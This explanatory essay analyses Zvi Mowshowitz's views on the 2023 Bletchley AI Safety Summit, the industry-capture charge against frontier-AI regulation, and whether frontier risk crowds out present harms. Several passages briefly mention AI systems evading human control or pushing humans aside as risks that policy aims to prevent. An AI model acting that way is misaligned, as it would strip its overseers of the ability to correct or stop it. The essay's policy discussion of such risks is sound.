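# Zvi Mowshowitz on the Bletchley Summit and the industry-capture objection

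## The summit, its Declaration and Mowshowitz's coverage

The British government held the AI Safety Summit for governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of artificial intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who covers AI in the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, judged the summit a modest success. Trade unions and campaign groups had called it a missed opportunity and complained that big technology companies dominated it. Their complaint is a form of the industry-capture objection, which holds that public policy has come to serve the companies it ought to govern. Whether Mowshowitz had a good answer depends a good deal on what the governments did at Bletchley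 and on his unusual mix of views about regulation.

### The summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the meeting. About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which reflects what the host wanted remembered. China took part, and a Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, spoke on AI safety, as did Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Russia did not join the Declaration.

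The government had settled the subject two months before the summit, when it published five objectives on 4 September. The first three named frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The fourth was joint research on safety, including ways to test what models can do. The fifth was to show how safe development lets people use AI for good. No objective mentioned harms from AI already in use, such as biased decisions or surveillance at work.

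The official case for such a narrow subject was that there was little time to prepare, because participants expected developers to release considerably more powerful models in 2024. The governments also held that many AI risks are international by nature, so no country could deal with them alone. Other forums already existed for bias, privacy and human rights, and the UK government summary cites the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty and the G7's Hiroshima process. Sunak had said on 26 October that work on the frontier should go ahead alongside action on immediate harms.

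The discussions covered somewhat more than the summit's objectives. For the first day, the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government team of AI researchers chaired by Ian Hogarth, prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Participants brought up false stories about election candidates, AI-assisted crime, and systems that repeat the discrimination in their training data. They disagreed about which risks should come first.

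The second day brought together world leaders and their deputies, leading AI developers and some representatives of civil society. Most of the wider consultation had happened beforehand, at events hosted by the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations before the summit. The government can fairly say that it listened to many groups, but far fewer of them attended the summit itself, where the companies were present.

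Several things came out of the two days besides the Declaration:

- A plan for testing. Governments committed, "depending on their circumstances", to build up their own capacity to evaluate models, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next ones.
- The AI Safety Institute, a UK government body for testing advanced models. It grew out of the Taskforce, and the government later renamed it the AI Security Institute.
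- A "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, with the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio in charge of the writing.
- Two further summits, in South Korea and then France.
- An £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support AI work in Africa.

Seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had also published company safety policies on 27 October at the government's request. These policies describe how a developer tests for and limits dangerous capabilities.

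None of this was legally binding. Several participants suggested that the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others wanted developers to prove certain models safe before releasing them, or governments to test models during training. Participants also debated open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The chair recorded all of these as matters for later summits.

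### The Declaration

The UK government published the official text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It is about ten paragraphs long and opens with the benefits of AI. The signatories affirm that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and note that organisations already use it in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice.

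The third paragraph covers present harms. The signatories write that AI poses significant risks in those same areas of daily life, and they list issues that need attention: human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias, privacy and data protection. They add the danger of manipulated or deceptive content and call all of these issues "critically important". Their response is milder, as they "welcome" the efforts of other international bodies. The text mentions employment only as a field in which AI is used, and does not mention job losses, the monitoring of workers or trade unions.

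The Declaration's fourth paragraph covers frontier AI. It highlights two dangers, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning a system that does something its makers did not want and cannot easily stop. The signatories say both are hard to foresee because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They worry most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but also about disinformation, which appears in the first half of the document too. The paragraph contains the Declaration's strongest wording, "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but the words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear anywhere in the document.

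Diplomacy limited the Declaration's language, since ministers from 28 countries had to find words that Washington and Beijing could both accept. Around the same time, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, signing for themselves, used stronger language. Their joint statement, whose signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, said that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They asked for compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, independent audits, and red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown.

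The signatories resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks. They accept that each country may classify and regulate AI according to its own circumstances, but say its rules should be proportionate and friendly to innovation. They also see a role for companies, civil society, academia and programmes to help developing countries. They say developers of frontier systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and they "encourage" but do not require these developers to be open about how they will measure and limit harmful capabilities.

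Under the Declaration's closing agenda, governments will build a shared, scientific understanding of frontier risks, and each will develop policies suited to those risks, including more transparency from developers, better tests and more expertise in government. They also promise to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. The Declaration sets no threshold, no deadline for any rule and no penalty.

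The Declaration gives more weight to frontier AI risk than to harms such as bias and privacy violations. A reader could cite the third paragraph as evidence that the governments remembered those harms, but the Declaration's agenda is "for addressing frontier AI risk", and it sets out no comparable agenda for them. Both Mowshowitz and the summit's critics could find support in the text.

The UK government (2023) announced the agreement in a press release on the opening day and gave the number of countries as 28, which matches the official list. The list includes Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the United States, China and most of the large European economies. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

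### What Mowshowitz believes about AI and regulation

Mowshowitz thinks advanced AI may kill everyone, but he is hostile to regulation on most other subjects. People who share that hostility often use it as a reason to dismiss the danger from AI.

Mowshowitz's sympathy for opponents of regulation shows most clearly in what he wrote about the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. The order infuriated many technologists and libertarians, who feared that its mild reporting rules would grow year by year until they stifled the industry. In *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), Mowshowitz calls himself "unusually sympathetic to this view". He writes that rules do ratchet up and are already strangling much of civilisation. He would gladly side with the objectors on almost any other issue, but he disagrees with them about AI because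 the people who build it could harm everyone else alive, and even kill them. In *On the Executive Order* (2023), he makes a milder version of the same complaint, saying he would love to see the energy that people bring to fighting AI rules applied to every other issue.

His view of what to regulate follows from the same fear. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, and Jim Fan of the chip company Nvidia argued that governments should regulate applications of AI, such as medical software or self-driving cars, and leave the underlying models alone. Mowshowitz replied in *Reactions to the Executive Order* that this approach fails once a model is capable enough. If a developer releases such a model for anyone to download, somebody will do every dangerous thing it makes possible, whatever the law forbids. He argued that policing applications would also be more intrusive, because the authorities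 would have to check what every user asks of every general-purpose model. Very large training runs are few and need huge concentrations of computing power, so a government can monitor them and leave everyone else alone.

It's a decent argument, though it assumes that the worst dangers will keep coming from the largest training runs. Mowshowitz partly concedes this difficulty. He thinks a government may one day have to lower its threshold, because better algorithms make it possible to train a more capable model with the same amount of computing. People who accept the argument will think a summit about frontier AI addresses the right problem, but those who worry mainly about unfair hiring systems, which may need very little computing power, will think it addresses a different one.

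Mowshowitz also makes an exception for AI in his support for competition. In *On the Executive Order*, he complains that government cripples competition in the rest of the economy, where it would do good, but promotes it in AI, where a race between companies puts everyone at risk.

Mowshowitz was fairly relaxed about the AI of 2023. He uses "mundane utility" for the everyday usefulness of AI and "mundane harms" for its ordinary damage, and he counts himself an optimist about the former. He regards much of what governments propose for present harms as paperwork or worse. He predicted that the executive order's help for people who lose their jobs to AI would be a "boondoggle", and that its attention to workplace concerns would leave workers worse off and speed up the job losses. He offered no evidence for this beyond his general view of such programmes. His view is relevant to the quarrel over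 the summit because unions were among the summit's loudest critics, and they tend to ask for protections against present harms, where he generally opposes regulation.

His position has not changed much since. In *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, part of the case for serious risk is that even a 95% chance of alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people mean, leaves at least a 5% chance of disaster. The chance could be a good deal higher, since obedient superintelligent systems competing for resources on behalf of their owners might still push humans aside. In the same interview, Mowshowitz opposes laws that dictate how companies train their models, because governments are too slow to undo a bad rule.

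### The posts and how to read them

Mowshowitz covered the order and the summit in five posts in early November 2023. He spent Halloween reading all of the order's nearly 20,000 words and published a close reading in *On the Executive Order*. The companion post, *Reactions to the Executive Order*, collects other people's responses. His roundup for the week of the summit, *AI #36: In the Background* (2023), does little more than note that the summit took place, and it leaves the company safety policies to a later post. He published *On the UK Summit* once he had had time to look at what happened. The last of the five, the roundup *AI #37: Moving Too Fast* (2023), dates from about 9 November, since it treats OpenAI's developer day and the end of the Hollywood actors' strike as that week's news and an application deadline of 10 November as still ahead.

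The posts are all long, and much of their length is other people's writing. Mowshowitz quotes a passage, often a whole Twitter thread, and comments on it in anything from one word to several paragraphs. He describes the method in *Reactions to the Executive Order* as collecting reactions and adding "my reactions to those reactions". In the summit post he reproduces the Declaration this way, stopping every paragraph or two to respond.

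Mowshowitz is easy to misquote because he usually introduces other people's words with a name and a colon, then adds his own comment without a label. In the summit post, for instance, the claim that the meeting produced four breakthroughs comes from Hogarth, who ran the Taskforce and had an interest in saying so. Mowshowitz's own phrase, a few lines later, is "modest wins". LessWrong, a discussion forum, also republishes his posts with readers' comments underneath, and some of the commenters were much more excited than he was.

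In his summit post, Mowshowitz gives one sentence to the open letter against the summit, which the Trades Union Congress drafted with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Under the heading "Some Are Not Easily Impressed", he reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, has signed the letter "together with a bunch of trade unions and others", and that it calls the summit a lost opportunity dominated by big tech. He does not say whether he agrees. He adds a sentence on Marcus's view of the Declaration, then turns to the deputy prime minister's views on open-source software.

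Mowshowitz sets out his arguments in response to talk of industry capture in "Bigger Tech Bigger Problems", a section of *AI #37: Moving Too Fast*. A Politico profile of Bruce Reed, the White House official in charge of Biden's AI policy, prompted the section, and in it Mowshowitz defends Biden's executive order.

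## The charge of industry capture and Mowshowitz's answer

### The open letter

Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and Open Rights Group released their open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. The TUC brings together 48 unions with about 5.5 million members, and the other two groups campaign on data and digital rights. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed. Connected by Data's press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), names signatories including the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. Marcus signed late because the letter got lost in his email, and wrote that "we can't let big tech call all the shots".

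In the letter, which the TUC published in full, the signatories complain that the summit is a "closed door event" that has marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the government has involved civil society only selectively. They also object that the summit dwells on remote existential risks from frontier systems, "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They want to discuss harms that are already happening, such as workers being fired by algorithms, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police using discredited software to predict crime. They add that small businesses and artists are losing out as a handful of companies gain power.

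They make the modest demands that governments tackle these harms and that the people most exposed to them have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at Bletchley and afterwards. They do not ask Sunak to cancel the summit or drop frontier risk, and they say that dealing with today's problems would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

The signatories never use the phrase "regulatory capture". Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, came closest when she said there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and that the summit reflected it. AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress* reproduces the remark.

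The full charge has three parts: the companies dominated the summit, a focus on frontier AI serves their interests, and the government adopted that focus for that reason. The letter asserts the first, hints at the second, and leaves readers to infer the third. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group was blunter in the press release, accusing the government of letting businesses that profit from AI set the country's agenda.

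Before the summit, Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, explained why companies would want governments to worry about their most advanced products. In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, she noted that when OpenAI called for regulation, it usually added a qualifier, such as "models that exceed a particular threshold", which left out everything it was already selling. Biden's executive order partly supports her point. Its safety-testing rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any model then on the market had needed, including GPT-4, according to Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*. But much of the rest of the order dealt with particular uses of AI, so products already on sale still received some attention.

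### Agenda capture and entry-barrier capture

People who complained of capture in late 2023 meant at least two things. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad policy that no company influenced is not capture, and neither is company influence that does the public no harm.

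In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture, in which established firms welcome strict rules such as licensing because newcomers cannot meet them. Wei and colleagues note that most people who talk about capture in AI mean this kind, called entry-barrier capture. Scholars now also count it as capture when companies get rules weakened or shape which problems policymakers think about. The open letter is mainly a complaint about agenda capture, in which companies influence what governments discuss and who takes part.

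Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, pressed the entry-barrier version of the charge the same week. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". LeCun accused OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture and predicted that, if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, replied that governments should act before the dangers arrived, according to Platformer. His reply gives a reason to regulate but does not address the accusation about motives.

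The following week, Ng extended his complaint to Bletchley. He wrote in his newsletter, *OpenAI Empowers Developers, AI Risk in the Spotlight*, that the White House and the summit's participants were making regulations that might stifle innovation and limit open source. He was wrong about the summit, which made no regulations.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the machine-learning site fast.ai, makes a more careful version of the argument, one that does not assume bad motives. Someone with full access to a powerful model has far more power than someone limited to a restricted service. Strict rules for frontier AI would leave full access with a few entrenched companies, which would then know more about the technology than anyone else, including the governments supposed to supervise them.

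Both camps feared concentrated power, but Ng and LeCun worried that governments would regulate models too much, while the letter's supporters mostly worried that they would regulate companies too little. On the summit's first day, twelve civil society participants called for enforceable law, independent testing and new powers to punish in the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), whose signatories included the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). The participants wrote that companies must not be allowed to "mark their own homework".

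The limited evidence favours the worry about agendas. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were American, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One thought developers had not made enough money from their products to be building regulatory moats, and another said barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts were more worried that rules would be weak or absent.

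An interviewee from a British think tank described companies holding workshops for policymakers to influence which harms they consider important. The same person worried that technical discussion turns a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into one for specialists. The letter's signatories feared something similar at Bletchley. These are the impressions of a small group of experts, most of whom did not think American AI policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring it captured while the argument over regulation is still going on.

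### The three stories

In *AI #37*, Mowshowitz sorts the objections to government action on AI into three stories. The first is that regulation will strangle AI as it has other industries. The second is that it is too early to act, so governments will lock in bad decisions and incumbents may benefit. The third is that regulation, along with any warning that AI might do more than mundane harm, is a ploy by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and perhaps Anthropic to capture their regulators, and perhaps also clever marketing.

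Mowshowitz finds the worries about strangulation and bad timing reasonable and partly shares them, but he writes that the story about a ploy "has never made much sense".

His main evidence is Bruce Reed, Biden's AI adviser, whom the Politico profile portrayed as deeply worried about AI and especially about Big Tech. Reed had earlier favoured changes to technology law that Mowshowitz considered serious mistakes and clearly hostile to the large companies. It would be odd for Google and Microsoft to run their scheme through him. Mowshowitz also says that his direct experience strongly contradicts the idea of an industry ploy, and that he is "rather confident" Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not get the computing threshold put into the order. He gives no details to support either claim.

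Mowshowitz writes that Google and Microsoft are of course trying to tilt the rules in their favour, because companies always do, and that the public must guard against it. But he denies that it follows that the policy is mainly aimed at protecting them, or that everyone who warns of existential risk is lying or deluded.

*Reactions to the Executive Order* offers further evidence from Bindu Reddy, who runs Abacus.AI and dislikes regulation. She complained that the order burdened AI models while leaving search engines alone, and concluded that "this isn't good for OpenAI". Mowshowitz was delighted that an opponent of the order thought one of its supposed beneficiaries would lose from it. This is a fair debating point, but it rests on one executive's guess, and an order that favoured search engines over OpenAI would still benefit Google.

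The same post contains better evidence from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers sympathetic to open AI development, who found no licensing requirement in the order and judged it good news for openness on balance. Licensing is the standard example of a rule that keeps newcomers out. The order did make developers report on very large training runs, but Mowshowitz argued that a report costs little compared with that much computing power. He has a much stronger case than those who charge that the order, as Biden signed it, created a barrier to entry. He takes seriously the remaining fear, that its rules would grow.

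### If only large companies can prove a model safe

The entry-barrier argument can hold even if no companies conspired to bring about regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, LeCun, the economist Tyler Cowen and others signed a letter against the executive order. They argued that requiring developers to show their models are safe would lead to a handful of big companies dominating the industry. They also thought the order's definition of a potentially dangerous model was too broad, but had not said which part they would remove. Mowshowitz asked them which part, since the definition covered models that could make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control.

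Mowshowitz's reply to the main point is "huge if true". If only big companies can prove that an advanced model is safe, society can let only those companies build such models, let everyone build them without proof, or let no one build them.

Mowshowitz thinks the signatories want everyone to be free to build because they hate leaving it to the big companies, and he suspects they would hate a general ban even more. He argues that if the models could cause a catastrophe, building them without proof is not acceptable. Then either only big companies can build them or nobody can, and he says the case for nobody "makes some very excellent points". Since he is willing to consider stopping Google and OpenAI too, he is unlikely to be serving their interests.

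Mowshowitz's answer shifts the dispute from market power to danger. If advanced models are dangerous enough, a rule that only a few companies can meet may be justified even though it protects them from competition. People who think the danger is remote will prefer to let everyone build, and the three options give them no reason to change their minds. But Mowshowitz is right that they need to argue about the danger, because pointing out who profits from the rule won't settle the matter.

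A government may also be able to avoid the choice by paying for the testing if smaller developers cannot afford to prove their models safe. But that would be harder for open-source models, because Mowshowitz holds that a proper test must cover modified versions as well.

Mowshowitz also does not address the problem raised in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. If only a few companies are allowed to build the most capable models, officials will depend on those companies for much of what they know about the models. A rule that he could defend on safety grounds might therefore make agenda capture worse.

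### What the reply leaves out

Mowshowitz's reply is mostly about motive, but capture doesn't require bad motives on the government's part. Under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, well-meaning officials can produce a captured policy if companies influence them and the public is worse off as a result. Mowshowitz partly concedes this, writing that it would be no shock if rules intended to crack down on big corporations ended up helping them, because that happens a lot. Reed's dislike of Big Tech is good evidence of what the White House intended, but weak evidence of how the policy would turn out. Platformer saw no conspiracy either, but still concluded that the AI industry was being regulated "largely on its own terms", since the order created paperwork for developers without really hindering them.

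His evidence is also American. Reed worked for Biden, and his opinions don't show whom Sunak's officials invited to Bletchley, so a critic could accept everything Mowshowitz says about Washington and still think that companies had captured the summit. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, even cited Biden's order to support the critics' side. She told the leaders and executives at the summit that there was momentum against concentrated power "outside of this room", and gave as an example the order's request that the US competition regulator consider new rules for AI.

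Mowshowitz doesn't discuss the invitations, and the record on them is mixed. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit for Sunak, expected about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry and related fields as confirmed attendees. Of those 40, 34 were technology companies, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

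By that count the companies did not dominate. But most of the 46 were universities, academies and research institutes, and one of them, Cohere for AI, was the research arm of a company that was itself on the industry list. The list includes no trade union, so the unions' complaint that they were shut out is correct. It also includes none of the three groups that drafted the letter, though AI Now and Mozilla both signed the letter and attended. Kak was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, according to AI Now Institute's *Global Leaders Commit to Pre-Deployment AI Safety Testing*.

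People who took frontier risk seriously also complained about access. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, signed the civil society statement that CDT published. The signatories wrote that the government had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI, and that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts could concentrate power further. One can agree with this criticism and still think Sunak chose the right subject.

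A defender of the summit could make several points that Mowshowitz did not. Chinese and Western scientists, not only companies, expressed fear of frontier AI in their joint statement. The companies also disagreed with one another, and Meta attended while its chief scientist was accusing three other guests of fear-mongering. A focus on frontier models draws official attention to the largest developers, which their lobbyists would not normally want. Wei and colleagues found that companies had pushed governments to regulate individual uses of AI and leave general-purpose models alone.

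These points most weaken the claim that the government chose the summit's subject because the companies wanted it. The letter's signatories offer no direct evidence for that claim. Arguing that the summit imposed nothing binding, and so raised no barrier to anyone, helps the defence less than it seems to, because most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues would expect voluntary promises from an industry that had got its way. The company safety policies are open to the same suspicion, because a company that publishes its own standard early may influence the one a government later adopts.

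### The charge since 2023

Mowshowitz has continued to answer the entry-barrier version of the charge. In *AI #132 Part 2*, from September 2025, he responds to an article in which Peter Goettler, head of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against AI regulation. The claim that regulation favours big players is "typically very true", Mowshowitz writes, but "bizarrely applied especially in AI".

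AI Now continued to make the agenda version of the charge. During the Paris summit of February 2025, its *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* complained that companies and governments were settling the terms of an AI race behind closed doors. Bletchley has come to look better by comparison. Nadesalingam, in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, treats it as a serious effort to govern the technology and the later meetings as more like a trade show.

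Accusations of capture can serve commercial interests too. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on LessWrong, recommends being as suspicious of companies that oppose regulation as of companies that ask for it. Wei and colleagues list LeCun and Andreessen among the accusers whose claims seem to suit their own interests. That charge is harder to make against the unions and human rights groups behind the open letter, because they had no AI models to sell.

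The charge is still made in American politics. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

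Mowshowitz's argument from the three options still applies to a plan like this, because the danger may justify the rules whoever proposes them. His argument from Bruce Reed no longer applies, because in 2023 he could point out that the official in charge of the policy distrusted the big companies, whereas Amodei runs one of the companies his law would govern.

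## The charge that frontier risk crowds out present harms

Someone can drop the accusation of capture and still think the summit at Bletchley did damage. On this view, talk of frontier risk takes attention away from the harms AI already does, whoever started the talk and whatever their motives. This displacement claim runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments have only so much attention to give to AI.
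2. At Bletchley, frontier risk took most of it.
3. Present harms therefore got less attention than they deserved.

The conclusion also assumes that present harms deserved more attention and that they would have got it if Sunak had chosen another subject. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, doubts the second assumption. He thought that without this summit there would have been nothing at all, and wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that "the alternative was not a better summit".

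Martin takes the general worry seriously, though. He recalls that a decade or two ago governments warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11". The threat turned out to be almost non-existent, and while officials prepared for it they paid less attention to the flawed software behind everyday data theft and disruption. He fears that hype about extinction could have the same effect on AI policy. His example involves no industry capture, so one risk can displace another without it. Companies could also capture policy without mentioning frontier risk, for example by persuading a government to pass a weak law on hiring software.

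Critics often combined this charge with that of industry capture. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). They also argued that doomsday talk served the technology companies, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recount in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. After the summit, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to the neglect of present harms without alleging industry capture. He said in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* that researchers had spent a decade working out remedies for the harms of existing systems, and that a summit on frontier AI meant this work was "effectively being ignored".

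Vice President Kamala Harris put the same objection more gently in a speech in London on the summit's first day. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this dispute as the greatest point of contention during and after the summit.

Frontier risk did take up most of the agenda at Bletchley. Only one of the first day's four roundtables on risk dealt with society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 programme* lists that roundtable's topics as election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and global inequality. Other subjects went to the earlier consultation events because, as the British Academy's *Roundtable Possibilities of AI for the public good Summary* explains, the government had limited the summit to frontier AI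 safety.

Swoboda and colleagues think that choice was natural for an international meeting, much as a climate summit focuses on global warming and leaves habitat loss and air pollution to others. That defence is fair only if someone is dealing with the other problems elsewhere.

### "Why not both"

Mowshowitz answers this charge in his November 2023 post on the summit, where he quotes a report by Kanjun Qiu, a delegate who ran the AI company Imbue. Qiu wrote that an early keynote speaker had called the choice between near-term and catastrophic risks a "false debate". Qiu added that many remedies help with both and that it was not clear there were strict trade-offs. Mowshowitz replied "Yes yes yes", and wrote that the supposed trade-off "is itself a distraction from doing good things".

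In *AI #37*, Mowshowitz complains that people worried about algorithmic bias treat the matter as a conflict, while people worried about existential risk "dutifully continue to say 'why not both'". He also says the existential concerns, and the measures they require, will soon affect everyone else's concerns.

Qiu's example of a shared remedy was making infrastructure such as water supplies, computer networks, nuclear sites and media platforms harder to attack. A water company that repairs its software keeps out this year's criminals, and the same repair would hinder a later attacker with a much more capable model. The company can pay for the work without deciding which danger is worse.

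This example fits security much better than it fits the harms raised in the open letter. More secure networks don't help a worker fired by an algorithm or a borrower penalised for their postcode. Legal liability might have been a better example for Mowshowitz. Qiu reported agreement at the summit that developers should be responsible for at least some of what people do with their models, and Mowshowitz strongly approved. A developer that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent discrimination as well as catastrophe. But the rule would not cover a lender that builds its own crude scoring system.

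Remedies that address both kinds of harm also do not settle how to divide the agenda, the money and the seats. A minister who cares about both still has only two days and about 150 places to allocate. The unions wanted some of those places, and acknowledging that both problems matter does not meet that demand.

Mowshowitz later conceded part of this. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he accepts that anyone with limited resources has to choose, and that focus can be limited, especially in politics. He maintains that such conflicts are uncommon because most measures against one kind of harm either help with the other or don't affect it. Swoboda and colleagues mostly reject the displacement claim but also allow for some trade-offs. Someone worried about current systems might prioritize removing bias and toxicity from training data, while someone worried about extinction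 might consider that useless.

In the same post, Mowshowitz argues that the damage is mostly in the other direction. He thinks concerns about AI "ethics" have made officials less willing to hear about existential risk, to the point where the American administration could hardly bear the word "safety". This is hard to reconcile with "why not both", because if one worry can put officials off another, the two compete politically even when their remedies are compatible.

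### The harms Mowshowitz doubts

Mowshowitz's "why not both" is less persuasive because he doubts some of the present harms. Qiu described research in which a model recommended careers in diplomacy to affluent users 90% of the time and careers in history to poor users 75% of the time. Mowshowitz questioned whether this was bias. "Sounds like good advice?" he wrote, arguing that rich people have big advantages in diplomacy, while historians compete on more level ground. He added that complaints about a biased model are often, though "far from always", complaints that reality is biased.

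He was also unmoved by warnings about elections. Qiu warned that elections in 2024 would affect 3.6 billion people and that there was no clear strategy against misinformation. Mowshowitz called this "a false note". He saw no evidence that AI was making things worse on balance, and wanted more work on using language models for defence. In *AI #37* he argues that the demand is mainly for crude fakes, and that anyone who cares enough to tell real from false will be able to.

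A signatory of the open letter could use these comments against Mowshowitz. A lender could defend postcode profiling, one of the letter's examples, in Mowshowitz's terms by saying that people in some areas default more often. Even where this is true, it can be an unfair reason to refuse a particular person, and every refusal helps to keep the area's default rate where it is. The signatory could add that people with Mowshowitz's doubts would neglect present harms even with unlimited time, because they would give those harms low priority.

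He may well be right about election fakes, which is a question of fact, and he did not dismiss everything on Qiu's list. Qiu also mentioned an experiment with a deliberately biased writing assistant. People who used it tended to adopt its opinions, and only 34% noticed the bias. Mowshowitz found this unsurprising but was glad to have a concrete result.

The summit's organisers also treated present harms as real. Hogarth said that his Taskforce had held parallel sessions on harms to society and on catastrophic cyber, chemical and biological risks, and that "we care about both". The official programme partly supports him, but its session on society concerned the integration of *frontier* AI, so it did not cover the older and simpler software behind many of the letter's complaints.

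Mowshowitz and the critics drew opposite lessons from Hogarth's remarks. He wrote that governments had got as far as catastrophic risks but still needed to reach existential ones. He and the unions each thought the summit had neglected the problem that mattered most to them.

### What the survey experiments found

In 2023 people argued over the displacement claim with very little evidence. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one version of it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

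Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. In the third experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

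Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

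The one hint of displacement came in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger but not an exact repeat, because its participants were American and only the second experiment had British ones.

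Mowshowitz overstated the findings when he called them "rather definitive" and thought they showed existential warnings clearly raising concern about immediate harms. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment, but the rise was smaller in the third and not significant after correction. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

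The experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines do not make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, while a minister who gives a session, a budget or a team of researchers to one danger has less left for the others. Public concern does not determine ministers' choices, either. Mowshowitz observes in *AI #37* that polls show support for regulating both everyday and existential dangers, but that voters do not treat either as a priority.

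*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around already documented harms.

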